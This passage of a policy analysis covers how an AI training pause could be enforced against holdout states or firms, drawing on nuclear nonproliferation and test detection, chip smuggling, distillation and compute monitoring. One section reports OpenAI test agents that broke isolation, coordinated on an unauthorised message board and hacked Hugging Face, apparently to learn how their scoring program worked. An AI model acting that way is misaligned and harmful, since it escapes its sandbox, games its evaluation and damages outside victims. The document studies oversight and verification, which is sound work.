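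The company might find it easier to keep its address and move only its computing. A CBS News investigation, described in Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia AI Chips Reach Chinese-Linked Firms, Raising US Security Concerns* (2026), found that some Chinese-owned companies in the United States had bought advanced Nvidia chips and then leased or sold them to companies in Southeast Asia. A coalition that tracked only where companies were registered would miss such transfers.

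### Brokers of chips and copied models

Chip brokers resemble Khan more closely than developers do. American prosecutors have charged 17 people in six investigations over the alleged smuggling of chips worth billions of dollars, according to Business Today's *US launches criminal probe into Megaspeed over suspected semiconductor export violations*. The investigation of Megaspeed, a Singapore-based company that had been buying Nvidia chips, became public in November 2026. Officials have not announced any charges against the company.

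The methods allegedly used to smuggle Nvidia hardware into China resemble Khan's. *Prosecutors Map Nvidia's Smuggling Route to China* (Dennis, 2026) reports shell companies and false paperwork in four federal cases, and EconoTimes adds relabelled goods and stops in Southeast Asia. Dennis also notes that the agency policing the trade has little money.

Chip smuggling appears to be large enough to supply frontier-scale projects. Law360's *Feds Claim Calif. Man Smuggled $300M In Servers To China* describes the arrest of a company owner accused of helping to smuggle more than $300 million worth of servers. If all of that money had gone to H100s at $30,000 each, it would have bought 10,000 chips, enough to reach 10²⁶ FLOP in about four months under Scher and colleagues' assumptions. The real number is probably lower, because servers contain other expensive parts. Epoch AI estimates that between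 290,000 and 1.6 million advanced Nvidia chips reached China by the end of 2025, according to The Blaze's *Nvidia scandal gets crazier* (2026). Even the lowest figure would be enough for several frontier-scale projects if one organization controlled all the chips.

Models can also spread through distillation. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accuses three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. OpenAI made a similar accusation against Moonshot in September, as Ruberry (2026) reported in *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models*. The following month, anonymous sources told The Information that Moonshot and DeepSeek had relied heavily on answers from OpenAI's flagship model, GPT-6 Astra, to train their latest models.

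These accusations are hard to assess. IBTimes UK's *DeepSeek and Moonshot AI Accused of Copying GPT-6 Astra Capabilities* notes that nobody has published account records or training data to support the claim about Astra, and that Moonshot has denied building its models by distillation. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) adds that the official disclosures don't show how much distillation has contributed to Chinese AI as a whole.

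Distillation does happen, though. Mediafax's *China își antrenează modelele AI cu răspunsurile ChatGPT* summarises a Reuters investigation of more than 300 papers, patents and other documents. In one example, researchers in Shanghai turned about 5,000 answers from an OpenAI model into 10,750 training examples for a model made by Alibaba. Distillation is legal in itself, but OpenAI and Anthropic restrict the use of their models' answers to build competing models. At talks in July, Chinese officials said they were willing to act on proven theft.

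Blocking one source may only send copiers to another. Anthropic said early evidence suggested that its new defences had cut the data distillers collected by 90 to 99 percent, but sources told reporters that Chinese developers had turned to OpenAI instead. The AI Futures Project argues that an American slowdown would help in a different way, by leaving copiers with less capable models to learn from. A holdout with good researchers could still combine what it had copied with its own improvements.

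### Where the comparison fails

Khan's customers still had much work to do. RUSI says much of Libya's equipment was barely unpacked, which some accounts attribute to a lack of expertise and a weak state. Albright and Hinderstein thought Libya could have assembled its plant in four or five years with the network's continued help. North Korea made its bombs from plutonium that it produced in its own reactor, as the physicist Norman Dombey pointed out in a letter to the London Review of Books.

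A frontier AI company has the researchers, the chips and the model, so it could complete a system without a customer's help. Khan's network left its customers to build the weapon themselves, and Libya could not do so even with a government's money. Stolen parameters are also far more useful than stolen blueprints, because a thief with suitable chips could run the model at once. Distillation is closer to what Khan sold, since the copier still has to train a model and usually reproduces only some of the original's abilities.

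In other respects, a company is much easier to deal with than Khan was. His work was scattered among small workshops, some run by people who did not know what they were making, and he kept selling for well over a decade. A company like Anthropic has offices, named executives, large electricity bills and thousands of customers who would notice if it disappeared, and the Commerce Department knew whom to call in June.

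### Whether a private holdout needs a state

Khan depended on Pakistan for his laboratory, his surplus centrifuges and his safety. In early 2004 US Secretary of State Colin Powell told Musharraf that Washington would publish its evidence within weeks, and Khan was soon in custody. His foreign suppliers had no such protector, but they operated for years because officials did not know what the suppliers were doing or did not check. Once the network was exposed, authorities in at least ten countries began pursuing cases.

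A frontier developer could not rely on that kind of inattention for long, because it needs a large site, a power supply and a steady flow of chips, and it could keep these only if its government was willing. If such a developer ignored a pause, other countries would be right to treat its government as the holdout. Brokers can last much longer. American officials began looking into the Singapore company in 2024 and were still investigating more than two years later. A small developer might also go unnoticed if the cap was low, since a hundred H100s fit into about thirteen ordinary servers.

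The Security Council could pass an equivalent of Resolution 1540 for AI, requiring every country to outlaw private training above a set limit, whether or not it had joined the pause. A government could then no longer say that a developer on its territory was breaking no law, and brokers would have fewer places to operate from. The resolution would do little about a government that chose to license the developer. The United States or China could also veto it.

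## AI has no test explosion: how a holdout might be noticed

Outlawing private training runs would achieve little if nobody could detect them, and a government training its own model could be just as hard to notice. A holdout has less reason to hide than a cheater, and some holdouts would probably advertise what they had built. But countries that joined a pause would want to know how far a holdout had got, and the holdout would have no duty to tell them. With nuclear weapons, other countries have often learned of a holdout's progress from a test explosion.

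### What a test tells other countries

Analysts can use the shock waves from a nuclear explosion to work out when and where it happened and roughly how powerful it was. If radioactive gas or dust escapes, they can also prove that the explosion was nuclear. A test is also hard for governments to ignore. India and Pakistan both tested nuclear weapons in May 1998, and the UN Security Council condemned the tests on 6 June.

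The main tool for detecting nuclear tests is the International Monitoring System, which the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty Organization (CTBTO) runs to check compliance with the 1996 ban. According to CTBTO's *International Monitoring System Map*, the finished system will have 321 stations and 16 laboratories in 89 countries. CTBTO (2026) reported in July that more than 90 percent of these facilities were running.

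The 170 seismic stations measure shock waves in the ground. Eleven hydroacoustic stations pick up sound in the oceans, and sixty infrasound stations pick up sound in the air that is too low for people to hear. Eighty radionuclide stations sample the air for radioactive particles and gases, which the laboratories help to identify.

The 1996 treaty has never taken effect because several of the 44 countries that must ratify it have not. The sensors operate anyway and can detect tests by countries that refused to sign, such as North Korea.

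### North Korea's small first test

North Korea announced on 3 October 2006 that it would test a nuclear bomb, and tested one on 9 October. Two hours before the test, it told Chinese officials to expect a yield of about four kilotons, according to Arms Control Today's *New Details Emerge on NK Nuclear Program*. The actual yield was less than one kiloton. *Did North Korea Successfully Conduct a Nuclear Test?* gives first-test yields for seven other countries, from about 9 kilotons for Pakistan to 60 for France.

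According to CTBTO's *2006 DPRK Announced Nuclear Test*, the monitoring system was only 60 percent operational at the time, but more than twenty of its seismic stations recorded the explosion, including one in South America. Governments that had signed the treaty received an automatic estimate of the time, place and magnitude in less than two hours. Two days later they had a detailed analysis, and the data narrowed the location to well under 1,000 square kilometres.

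For several days, outsiders were unsure whether the explosion was nuclear and whether the bomb had failed. Garwin and von Hippel, in *A Technical Analysis*, attribute the doubts to the low yield and the lack of reported radioactivity. Seismic, ocean and air-pressure sensors can't show whether an explosion was nuclear. The Congressional Research Service's *North Korea's 2009 Nuclear Test* explains that scientists accept only radioactive material as proof.

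That proof came on 16 October, when the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (2006) announced that air samples taken on 11 October contained radioactive debris. Two weeks after the test, a station at Yellowknife, Canada, 7,500 kilometres away, also measured raised levels of the radioactive gas xenon-133. Wind models showed that the gas could have come from North Korea. Only ten of the forty planned stations for detecting such gases were working then.

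The Security Council imposed sanctions on 14 October, before the United States publicly confirmed the test. North Korea's own announcement had made it easier to act quickly. Even with the radioactive proof, analysts could not agree on what the test showed about North Korea's ability. It might have tried a simple bomb, or a smaller, more advanced one that would fit on a missile.

### Bombs without a test

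South Africa built six nuclear devices and never carried out a full test. It used a simple design that fires one piece of uranium into another, a type the United States had not tested before dropping one on Hiroshima. In 1977 a Soviet satellite detected a test site that South Africa was preparing in the Kalahari desert. South Africa abandoned the site under pressure from the Soviet Union, the United States and others, but still went on to build the bombs. President F. W. de Klerk disclosed the bombs in March 1993, after South Africa had dismantled them.

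Pakistan could build a bomb years before it tested one in 1998, and American officials didn't need the tests to learn this. From 1985, American law made most aid to Pakistan depend on the president certifying each year that the country had no nuclear explosive device. Ronald Reagan and then George H. W. Bush did so until 1990, when Bush refused and the aid stopped. The earlier certifications suggest that a government can put off acting on secret intelligence when it needs the other country's help, though this would be much harder after a public test.

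There is also an apparent test that nobody has admitted. On 22 September 1979, an American Vela satellite built to detect nuclear explosions recorded a double flash of light over the ocean south of Africa, the pattern produced by a nuclear explosion in the atmosphere. A White House panel of scientists concluded that the signal was probably not a bomb, but many intelligence officials disagreed. Suspicion fell mainly on Israel, possibly with South African help. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, describes the evidence as mixed and adds that a similar test would face much stronger monitoring today.

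Stronger monitoring still has a lower limit, which CTBTO (2026) put at about 500 tonnes of TNT, roughly 3 percent of the Hiroshima bomb. In February 2026 the United States accused China of carrying out a secret test on 22 June 2020. Arms Control Today's *U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations* reports an American official's claim that the event had a magnitude of about 2.75. In a second statement, CTBTO (2026) confirmed two seismic events twelve seconds apart, both far below the size at which it can identify a nuclear test. CSIS's *Satellite Imagery Analysis of China’s Alleged 2020 Nuclear Test at Lop Nur* found nothing in satellite pictures that would prove or disprove the accusation.

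The contrast with AI is therefore not a simple one, but few states have kept their nuclear weapons secret for long. Baker counts ten states widely thought to have acquired them, of which only Israel and South Africa were slow to announce it. He reasons that states want the bomb largely for deterrence and prestige, both of which require other countries to know about it. An AI holdout might want prestige too, but if its new system was good at hacking, announcing it would warn the targets to fix their software.

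### A training run ends silently

When a developer finishes training a model, the result is a set of computer files. No signal leaves the building from which a distant observer could learn what the model can do. Even the developer has to test the model to find out, and may miss some of its abilities.

OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022, according to the safety document it published with the model, and announced it in March 2023. For about seven months, only OpenAI, its partners and the people it had invited to try GPT-4 knew about one of the most capable AI models in the world. During a pause, a holdout in OpenAI's position could have used that time to build a successor.

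Researchers usually compare models with benchmarks, which are standard sets of tasks. If they don't have access to a model, they depend on the developer's own figures. Developers that want customers have a reason to make a model look good. In 2025 Meta sent a popular ranking site a version of Llama 4 adjusted for conversation, not the version it released to the public. A holdout worried about sanctions might prefer to look weak, and could publish poor scores or none. Even an honest low score may understate what a model can do, because testers might get more out of it with better tools or instructions.

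### Launches and outside evaluations as proof

A product launch can be almost as public a proof of capability as a nuclear test. DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025 as an open-weight model, so researchers anywhere could check its abilities themselves. A week later, Nvidia's market value fell by nearly $600 billion in one day.

But DeepSeek chose when to release R1. A holdout that wanted to sell AI would have to show customers what its model could do, so it would be fairly easy to notice once it had something to sell. A government that wanted AI for espionage, or to speed up its own AI research, could use a model for years without releasing it, so the most visible holdouts might not be the most dangerous.

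Evaluations by outside experts are more trustworthy than a company's own claims, but the experts need access to the model, and a holdout could refuse it. If the holdout sold access over the internet, the experts could test that version as ordinary customers, but the company might be keeping a better one for itself.

### The Hugging Face breach

An accident can reveal a capability that a developer did not mean to show. For example, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July 2026, and Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July. OpenAI found only on 20 July that its own agents had probably been responsible, according to the technical report it published in August.

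OpenAI had been testing the agents' hacking ability. METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, reported on 26 August that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board. About 700 of them joined the attack. METR thought they attacked mainly to find out how the test's scoring program worked, rather than to steal the answers.

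The breach resembled a nuclear test in some ways. It happened on known dates, it had a victim outside the company, and it proved that the agents could break into a real business. But Hugging Face knew only that someone had broken in, whereas seismic readings in 2006 pointed to North Korea whether or not its government admitted to the test. The public learned of the link to OpenAI because OpenAI, which had the agents' records, chose to publish its finding. A holdout could have kept quiet, and investigators might then have taken much longer to identify it, if they ever did.

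The breach also revealed little about how much computing power had gone into the model, which most proposed caps would limit. Governments did not respond as they had to North Korea. In 2006, the Security Council imposed sanctions five days after North Korea's nuclear test. After the breach, Axios reported in September that Senator Josh Hawley had opened an inquiry. Accidents are a poor basis for monitoring because the most careful holdouts would have the fewest.

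### Construction seen from above

Launches and accidents usually come after training, but data centre construction comes before it and is slow. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* says that most large data centres take 18 to 30 months from concept to opening. The report follows a 100-megawatt data centre in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates, where satellite pictures showed work in May 2024, five months before the builder, Khazna, announced the project. In April 2025 Khazna claimed that the steel structures were complete, but a picture taken that month showed unfinished foundations.

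Pictures can also give a rough idea of a site's capacity, because chips produce heat and the cooling equipment often sits outside. Epoch AI used the cooling equipment at xAI's Colossus data centre in Memphis to estimate a power capacity of 200 to 500 megawatts, compared with a published figure of 300 megawatts.

The Federation of American Scientists is much less confident about finding a data centre whose location nobody has reported. Even a very large one may look like any other industrial building. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) is more optimistic, citing a program by the researcher Joshua Clymer that looks for data centres in satellite pictures. The program recognised every site in its sample that used more than 10 megawatts, enough for about 10,000 H100-equivalents, but missed all four smaller ones.

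The two reports may disagree less than they seem to. The program's score measures how often it recognised a data centre that was there, but not how many warehouses and factories it would wrongly flag in a search of a whole country. A government could have analysts check a few hundred false alarms, but not a few hundred thousand.

Koopmanschap and Barten of the Existential Risk Observatory compare the visibility of sites of different sizes. The table lists their findings alongside the time each size of site would need for a training run, under Scher and colleagues' low-precision assumptions.

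| Size in H100-equivalents | How visible it is, without deliberate concealment | Time to reach 10²⁴ FLOP | Time to reach 10²⁶ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | Conspicuous, and difficult to conceal | 3 hours | 12 days |
| 10,000 | Mostly detectable, chiefly by satellite | 28 hours | 4 months |
| 1,000 | Cooling equipment resembles that of a hospital or hotel | 12 days | 3 years |
| 100 | Fits in a 12-metre container | 4 months | 32 years |

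A cap near 10²⁶ FLOP would be much easier to monitor from outside than the 10²⁴ FLOP cap in the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues. To reach 10²⁶ FLOP in a few months, a developer needs a site that satellites would probably detect, but it could reach 10²⁴ in the same time at a site nobody would notice from outside. Better algorithms would make detection even harder.

The 10,000 figure rests on a single piece of public research, and Koopmanschap and Barten note that intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites. Koopmanschap and Barten could not rule out a hidden site of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents if a developer was actively concealing its work. Their estimates also leave out gaming chips and ordinary processors.

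Electricity use is another possible sign. A site with 10,000 H100-equivalents draws about 10 megawatts day and night, while most commercial buildings use much less at night. But some factories and cryptocurrency mines also run around the clock. An observer also needs the electricity company's records, which a holdout's government could refuse to hand over even if members of the pause agreed to share theirs.

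### Counting chips

The draft treaty's proposal to track chips may work better than searching for buildings. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) prefer chip tracking partly because the chip supply chain is so narrow.

Today's records fall far short of that. Koopmanschap and Barten use Epoch AI's count of 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide. Epoch had traced 15.7 million to the companies that owned them, but had identified the data centres for only about 15 percent of the total. Of the 4.5 million without a named owner, it attributed 1.12 million to China as a whole. The other 3.36 million belonged to smaller companies and unknown buyers.

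Koopmanschap and Barten expect that investigators could trace many of these too, leaving about a million untraced. They treat this as a rough upper limit on the size of a hidden cluster. The missing chips could belong to thousands of ordinary businesses, so the figure doesn't show that such a cluster exists. Epoch also looked only for large data centres that it could confirm from public sources.

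The gap still matters because a dangerous project would need only a small part of it. A project with ten thousand chips would use 1 percent of the missing million, or about one in every two thousand chips in the world. A coalition would need almost perfect sales records to rule out a hidden project of that size from those records alone.

Koopmanschap and Barten assume that the coalition controls chip production and every new chip goes straight to a monitored site, so inspectors have to search for old chips only once. This could work against a holdout that imports its chips, such as one of the Gulf states. Members would know roughly what they had sold it before the pause, and could watch for smuggling afterwards. If China stayed out, the coalition would have no reliable records from Chinese factories, and its estimate of how many chips China had would become less certain every year.

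### Knowing what the chips are doing

A coalition that found a large data centre in a holdout country would still not know whether its chips were training a model or serving customers. The Federation of American Scientists concludes that ordinary satellite pictures reveal little about either use. Pictures that record heat may eventually help. HotSat-2, a satellite launched in March 2026, can detect heat in patches 3.5 metres across, which might show whether a site is running but would not show what the chips were calculating.

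Nuclear inspectors have faced the same difficulty. Israel bombed a building in Syria in 2007, and the IAEA took several years to conclude that it had "very likely" been a secret reactor. Analysts had a suspicious building to study, and a reactor at least serves a different purpose from most buildings. But a data centre used for forbidden training might look exactly like a legal one.

With access, inspectors can do much better. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes security features inside chips, devices that record the data passing between chips, and sensors that measure their power use. Inspectors could use these to check a developer's account of its work, ideally without seeing its secrets. Much of this technology does not exist yet or has not been thoroughly tested. Almost all of it, like placing inspectors inside companies, also requires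 the cooperation of whoever owns the chips.

### How well nuclear verification has worked

In a 2023 study, Baker examines how often nuclear verification has missed a serious violation. He finds no known major failure of the strongest widely used system in each of three areas. For agreements against the spread of weapons, that system is IAEA inspections under the Additional Protocol, which gives inspectors wider access. For US–Russian arms limits, it is the inspections under the two countries' main missile treaties since 1987. For bans on testing, it is the International Monitoring System.

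The IAEA's earlier, weaker inspections missed secret facilities in Iraq, Iran, Libya and Syria. Baker found no case of a government trying to divert a bomb's worth of material from a site under the agency's full safeguards. Governments that wanted to cheat did so at other sites. Inspectors enforcing an AI pause might likewise do an excellent job at declared data centres but miss forbidden work at sites they don't know about.

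The strongest systems have a good record, but it is partly untested and would not include any violation that stayed secret. Baker knows of only one country, Iran, that pursued a weapon while it was applying the Additional Protocol. Inspectors found signs of undeclared work there but could not establish the details. At the end of 2021, the IAEA was still checking for secret nuclear activity in 60 of the 132 states where the protocol was in force. It depends heavily on tips from national intelligence agencies when it looks for hidden sites.

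Baker concludes that, with enough preparation, checking rules on large AI training runs by inspecting chips at sites that countries have opened could be about as manageable as checking nuclear agreements. This is encouraging for verifying that members of a pause comply, but it helps less with holdouts, because IAEA and missile inspections worked only where governments let inspectors in. Of the nuclear systems, only the International Monitoring System works on outsiders without their help, and it relies on detecting explosions, which AI development doesn't produce.

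### People who talk

That leaves spies and whistleblowers, who can sometimes explain what a building is for. Baker, Kulp and colleagues think whistleblower programmes could begin with little preparation, but their success would depend on how many people knew about a violation and how loyal those people were. A large AI project needs many skilled people, so a government would have trouble keeping them all quiet.

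The best-known nuclear example comes from Israel, a holdout. In 1986 Mordechai Vanunu, a former technician at the Dimona nuclear site, gave the Sunday Times photographs and a description of the work there. Experts used them to estimate the size of an arsenal that Israel has never acknowledged. Israeli agents abducted him, and an Israeli court sentenced him to 18 years in prison.

*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) suggests offering AI whistleblowers money, and asylum for themselves and their families. It cites an American programme that pays people who report financial crimes 10 to 30 percent of the penalties collected, and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. Rewards would probably bring in more reports, though some would be false. In a holdout country, the training might be legal and telling foreigners about it a serious crime, so asylum would probably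 matter more than money.

People may also be the only source of information about early research. Scher cites a study that found developers had used fewer than eight H100s to work out about half the ideas behind two well-known AI models. He knows of no method that could find every group of chips that small. Researchers often need far more chips to check that an idea works in a large model, which makes them easier to notice at that stage.

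### Before training ends, or after

The IAEA has tried to time its inspections of bomb material so that it would catch a theft before anyone could turn the material into a weapon. Baker gives the usual interval as one, three or twelve months, depending on the material. Critics say modern equipment has made these intervals too long.

By the same reasoning, the standard for AI is difficult to meet. Monthly visits to a site with 10,000 H100-equivalents could catch a 10²⁶ FLOP run in progress, but the site could exceed 10²⁴ FLOP between two visits. Under a cap that low, inspectors would have to watch the site continuously.

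A holdout would not be hosting the coalition's inspectors, so the coalition would have to rely mostly on what it could see before training began. It might have a year or more of warning if the holdout was building a large new data centre, but almost none if the holdout switched an existing one from serving customers to training.

Late detection would also be more serious than it was with the bomb. When North Korea tested in 2006, it had material for only a few weapons, and other countries could still try to keep it from making more or putting them on missiles. But a developer can copy a finished model, which is why Daley wants inspectors to catch a forbidden run in progress. To stop a dangerous model from being built, members of a pause would probably have to act on evidence of chips and buildings, while the holdout could still plausibly say it was only serving its customers.

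## How fast the capability spreads to those outside a pause

The time members had to act would depend on how quickly a holdout could match what they had already built. With nuclear weapons, catching up took years at best and usually decades. Chinese AI models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, according to Epoch AI. AI spreads faster, but comparing these figures overstates the difference because they measure different things.

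### First nuclear tests

| Country | First test | Years after the United States |
|---|---|---|
| United States | July 1945 | – |
| Soviet Union | August 1949 | 4 |
| Britain | October 1952 | 7 |
| France | February 1960 | 15 |
| China | October 1964 | 19 |
| India | May 1974 | 29 |
| Pakistan | May 1998 | 53 |
| North Korea | October 2006 | 61 |

Israel and South Africa are missing because neither has acknowledged a test. The dates make the bomb look slower to build than it was, since most of these countries started late. The Soviet Union needed four years from August 1945, when Stalin made the bomb a top priority, and China needed almost ten from its January 1955 decision to build one.

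Most of that effort went into making bomb material. The Manhattan Project spent roughly four-fifths of its budget on the plants at Oak Ridge and Hanford that produced enriched uranium and plutonium. The physicist Klaus Fuchs gave Moscow the plans for the American plutonium bomb, and the first Soviet device was a close copy, but the Soviet Union still had to find uranium, build a reactor and extract the plutonium.

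Secrecy slowed other countries' nuclear programs. In 1946 Congress cut Britain off from American nuclear secrets, although British scientists had helped design the bomb. Some governments also chose to delay building nuclear weapons or not to build them. India, for instance, waited 24 years after its first nuclear test before testing again.

### How far behind Chinese and open-weight models are

Epoch AI combines the results of many benchmarks into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. On this index, the best open-weight models were on average four months behind the best closed ones between January and May 2026. An earlier estimate, for January 2023 to October 2025, was three months.

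The four-month figure rests on a lenient test of whether an open model has caught up. Epoch recalculated the scores many times from random samples of the benchmark results, and counted an open model as having caught up if it scored higher in at least 5 percent of the recalculations. If the open model must have the higher score overall, the lag is six months. The average gap was eight points, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released more than eight months apart.

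Epoch found that Chinese models lagged by seven months on average, with gaps ranging from four to 14 months. It used a different method for this estimate, treating two models as equal if their scores were within one point. Nearly all the leading Chinese models are open-weight, so this lag and the one for open-weight models largely describe the same models. The two figures probably differ more because of the method and the period than because of anything specific to China.

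Government testers have found longer lags than developers claim. CAISI (2026), the US government's AI testing centre, judged that DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind the frontier in April 2026, while DeepSeek's own figures implied two months. The estimates differ partly because CAISI also used private tests, which developers can't prepare for as easily. On a public set of science questions, DeepSeek's model scored 90 percent and GPT-5.5 scored 96, but on CAISI's private test of rewriting programs in another language, they scored 44 and 78.

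In July, CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found a shorter lag. The Chinese company Z.ai, also known as Zhipu, had released GLM-5.2 in June. The model matched an OpenAI model from the previous December overall and an Anthropic model from February in hacking. AISI, Britain's AI Security Institute, estimated that open-weight models were four to seven months behind in hacking, compared with six to ten months for earlier models. But in October, Epoch used its own hacking index to estimate that the next version, GLM-5.3, was six to seven months behind. The tests differ, so it is hard to say whether this gap is closing.

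Some reports of China catching up use other measures. The Business Times' *US lead in AI over China narrows after DeepSeek gains* (2026) cites a Bloomberg Intelligence estimate that the best Chinese models scored 3 percent below their American rivals in October, compared with about 9 percent in May. A difference in scores can't be converted directly into months of lag. When the leading models score close to the maximum on a test, a model far behind them may score only a few points lower.

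A single release can also make the gap look smaller for a while. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reports that Moonshot's Kimi K3 beat the leading American models in a ranking for one kind of coding in July. But UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found it significantly worse at hacking than the newest frontier models.

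### A first weapon and a moving target

A country's first nuclear test shows when it reached a fixed threshold. India's bomb worked as a deterrent in 1974 even though American weapons had improved enormously since 1945. A lag in AI is measured against a frontier that keeps moving, so a developer that stays seven months behind for a year has still made a year's worth of progress. It can draw level only if it speeds up or the leaders slow down. A pause would stop the leaders, so developers outside it could catch up.

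The two technologies are easier to compare if we choose a fixed level of AI capability and ask when a second country reached it.

| Milestone | United States | Second country | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| First nuclear test | July 1945 | Soviet Union, August 1949 | 49 months |
| Two-stage hydrogen bomb | November 1952 | Soviet Union, November 1955 | 36 months |
| The level of GPT-4 | March 2023 | China, May 2024 | 14 months |
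| The level of GPT-5 | August 2025 | China, April 2026 | 8 months |

The date for GPT-4's level comes from Epoch's index. Epoch and CAISI each found Chinese models from April 2026 that were about as good as GPT-5. On this comparison AI still spread several times faster than the bomb, but the difference is between months and a few years, not months and decades. GPT-5's level is also an arbitrary point, whereas a first bomb changes what a country can threaten.

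### Why AI spreads faster

A newcomer to AI can buy or rent chips, so it does not need to build anything equivalent to a plutonium plant. It can learn much of the method from published research and from the people it hires, and a given amount of computing keeps getting cheaper as chips improve.

Copying a finished model is even faster. To test GLM-5.2, CAISI downloaded its parameters from a public website and ran them on cloud servers. No government could obtain a working bomb that way. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* includes an August 2025 finding that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics chip match frontier models from a year earlier or less.

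A model that is months behind the frontier can still do damage. In October 2026 Epoch reported that GLM-5.3 had turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users received the fixes, for about $1,000 per attack. A holdout that only wanted to use such a model would already have it. Building a better one would be harder, and how hard depends partly on how much computing power a given capability takes.

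### How quickly the compute requirement falls

Suppose a capability takes C calculations to train today, and algorithmic efficiency improves by a factor of g each year. After t years the same capability takes

C / gᵗ

calculations. If g is 3, the requirement after three years is 27 times smaller. If g is 6, it is 216 times smaller.

A model that needs 10²⁶ FLOP today would therefore need about 3.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP in three years at the slower rate. At the faster rate it would need about 4.6 × 10²³, less than half the cap in the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues. A developer could then train the model without exceeding the cap.

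The number of chips needed would fall just as fast. If training a model today takes ten thousand H100s about four months, training an equally capable one in the same time three years from now would take 370 H100s if g is 3, or 46 if g is 6. Satellites would probably find the site with ten thousand chips, but 46 would fit in half a shipping container.

Estimates of g vary widely. In 2024, Anson Ho and colleagues found that the compute language models needed to reach a given level of performance had halved about every eight months since 2012, which makes g about 2.8. Their uncertainty range for the halving time, five to 14 months, puts g between 1.8 and 5.3. Over three years, the compute needed would fall by a factor of 6 at the slow end and almost 150 at the fast end.

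Estimates of g vary even more when they come from pairs of individual models. In Epoch's tables, Google's Gemma 3 27B scored slightly higher than GPT-4 had two years earlier, with about nine times less training compute, which implies a g of about 3. Kimi K2.5, from January 2026, matched xAI's Grok 4 of the previous July with an estimated 86 times less training compute, which would make g implausibly high. More likely, xAI used its compute inefficiently, or the estimate for Grok 4, which Epoch labels speculative, is wrong.

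### Whether a pause would slow the gains

The formula assumes that g stays the same during a pause, but developers achieved these gains while they were free to train ever larger models. For example, Google trained Gemma 3 partly on the outputs of a larger model, so some of the ninefold saving depended on that larger model already existing.

A ban on large experiments would probably slow the gains somewhat. Scher cites a 2025 study by Gundlach and colleagues, which found that the benefit of several of the most important innovations depends on the size of the training run. A holdout with a few hundred chips might therefore benefit less from them than a frontier developer would.

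Restrictions on research could have a larger effect. Scher guesses that if frontier research became a crime, effort would fall to between 1 and 10 percent of its former level, though he calls the figure speculative. If it fell to 10 percent and progress slowed in proportion, three years of a pause would bring as much improvement as 0.3 years do now. The compute requirement would then shrink by a factor of 1.4 instead of 27 if g is 3, and by 1.7 instead of 216 if g is 6.

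But progress might not slow in proportion. The remaining researchers could concentrate on the most promising ideas, and Scher expects AI systems to do much of the research by the time an agreement takes effect. Copies of these systems would be harder to find than people. The ban would also have no legal force in a holdout country. If China stayed out, one of the world's two largest groups of AI researchers would carry on and could publish what it found. If only small countries stayed out, they would have to replace most of the world's research themselves.

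Imitation would slow too during a pause, once distillers had no newer models to copy. *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) reports that American action against distillation, together with chip controls, could widen China's lag to as much as nine months. A holdout could keep copying the existing models until it had nearly caught up. It would then have to discover the next improvement itself, which no Chinese developer has yet had to do for long.

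The measured lags are therefore more useful for estimating how soon a holdout would catch up with the paused developers than how fast it would advance after that. Even the catch-up time is uncertain, because a holdout short of chips might take much longer than its past lag suggests.

### Finke's four-month notice period

Finke bases the timing on data centre construction rather than algorithms. He sets the notice period to the shortest time in which anyone has yet built a frontier data centre, so that members would be free to respond before an outsider with newly acquired chips could start training.

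He assumes the limit is roughly what one American data centre contributes to a frontier training run today. He bases the notice period on the four-month record rather than the 12 months planned for the fastest gigawatt-scale site. Four months would be fairly short for a treaty. About 28 percent of the 86 international agreements in a study he cites had a notice period that short or shorter.

The calculation holds only if members can neither prevent nor predict an outsider's chip purchases. The draft by Scher and colleagues relies on controlling chips, which helps explain why it can require 12 months' notice of withdrawal. If that control failed, an outsider that matched the record construction time could train for eight months before a member was free to leave.

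Finke also assumes that construction times stay the same, and notes that they could fall if a smaller data centre became sufficient. Better algorithms would make a smaller one sufficient under any fixed limit on capability, but not under a limit on compute, because reaching that limit would still take a site of the same size. A notice period based on construction times doesn't help if the outsider already has a suitable data centre, or if members notice the construction late. A member that took two months to notice would only be free to respond two months after the site was finished.

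Omitting a withdrawal clause might not keep members in a treaty any longer. Under Article 62 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a state can sometimes leave a treaty after a fundamental change of circumstances that its parties did not foresee. Finke thinks a realistic chance of an outsider overtaking the members would probably qualify. But negotiators would almost certainly foresee that possibility, so a member might struggle to win with this argument.

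### Measuring an outsider's progress during a pause

Measuring the lag in months, as is usual, would be misleading once the frontier stopped advancing. Suppose that when a pause began, the best outside model matched what the leaders had achieved seven months earlier. Six months into the pause, the best outside model matches what the leaders had achieved two months before it began. Outsiders have closed most of the gap, but Epoch's method for China would count back eight months to the last day when the leaders were no better than that model, so the lag would appear to have grown.

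Members would do better to track the capability gap directly by giving the outsider's models and their own frozen ones the same private tests. They would need to test dangerous skills such as hacking separately, because a model can be much closer to the frontier in one field than in others. Once an outside model beat the frozen ones, the speed of further gains would show whether the holdout could make progress without anyone to copy. Testers could run open-weight models without the holdout's permission, but they couldn't test models the holdout kept secret.

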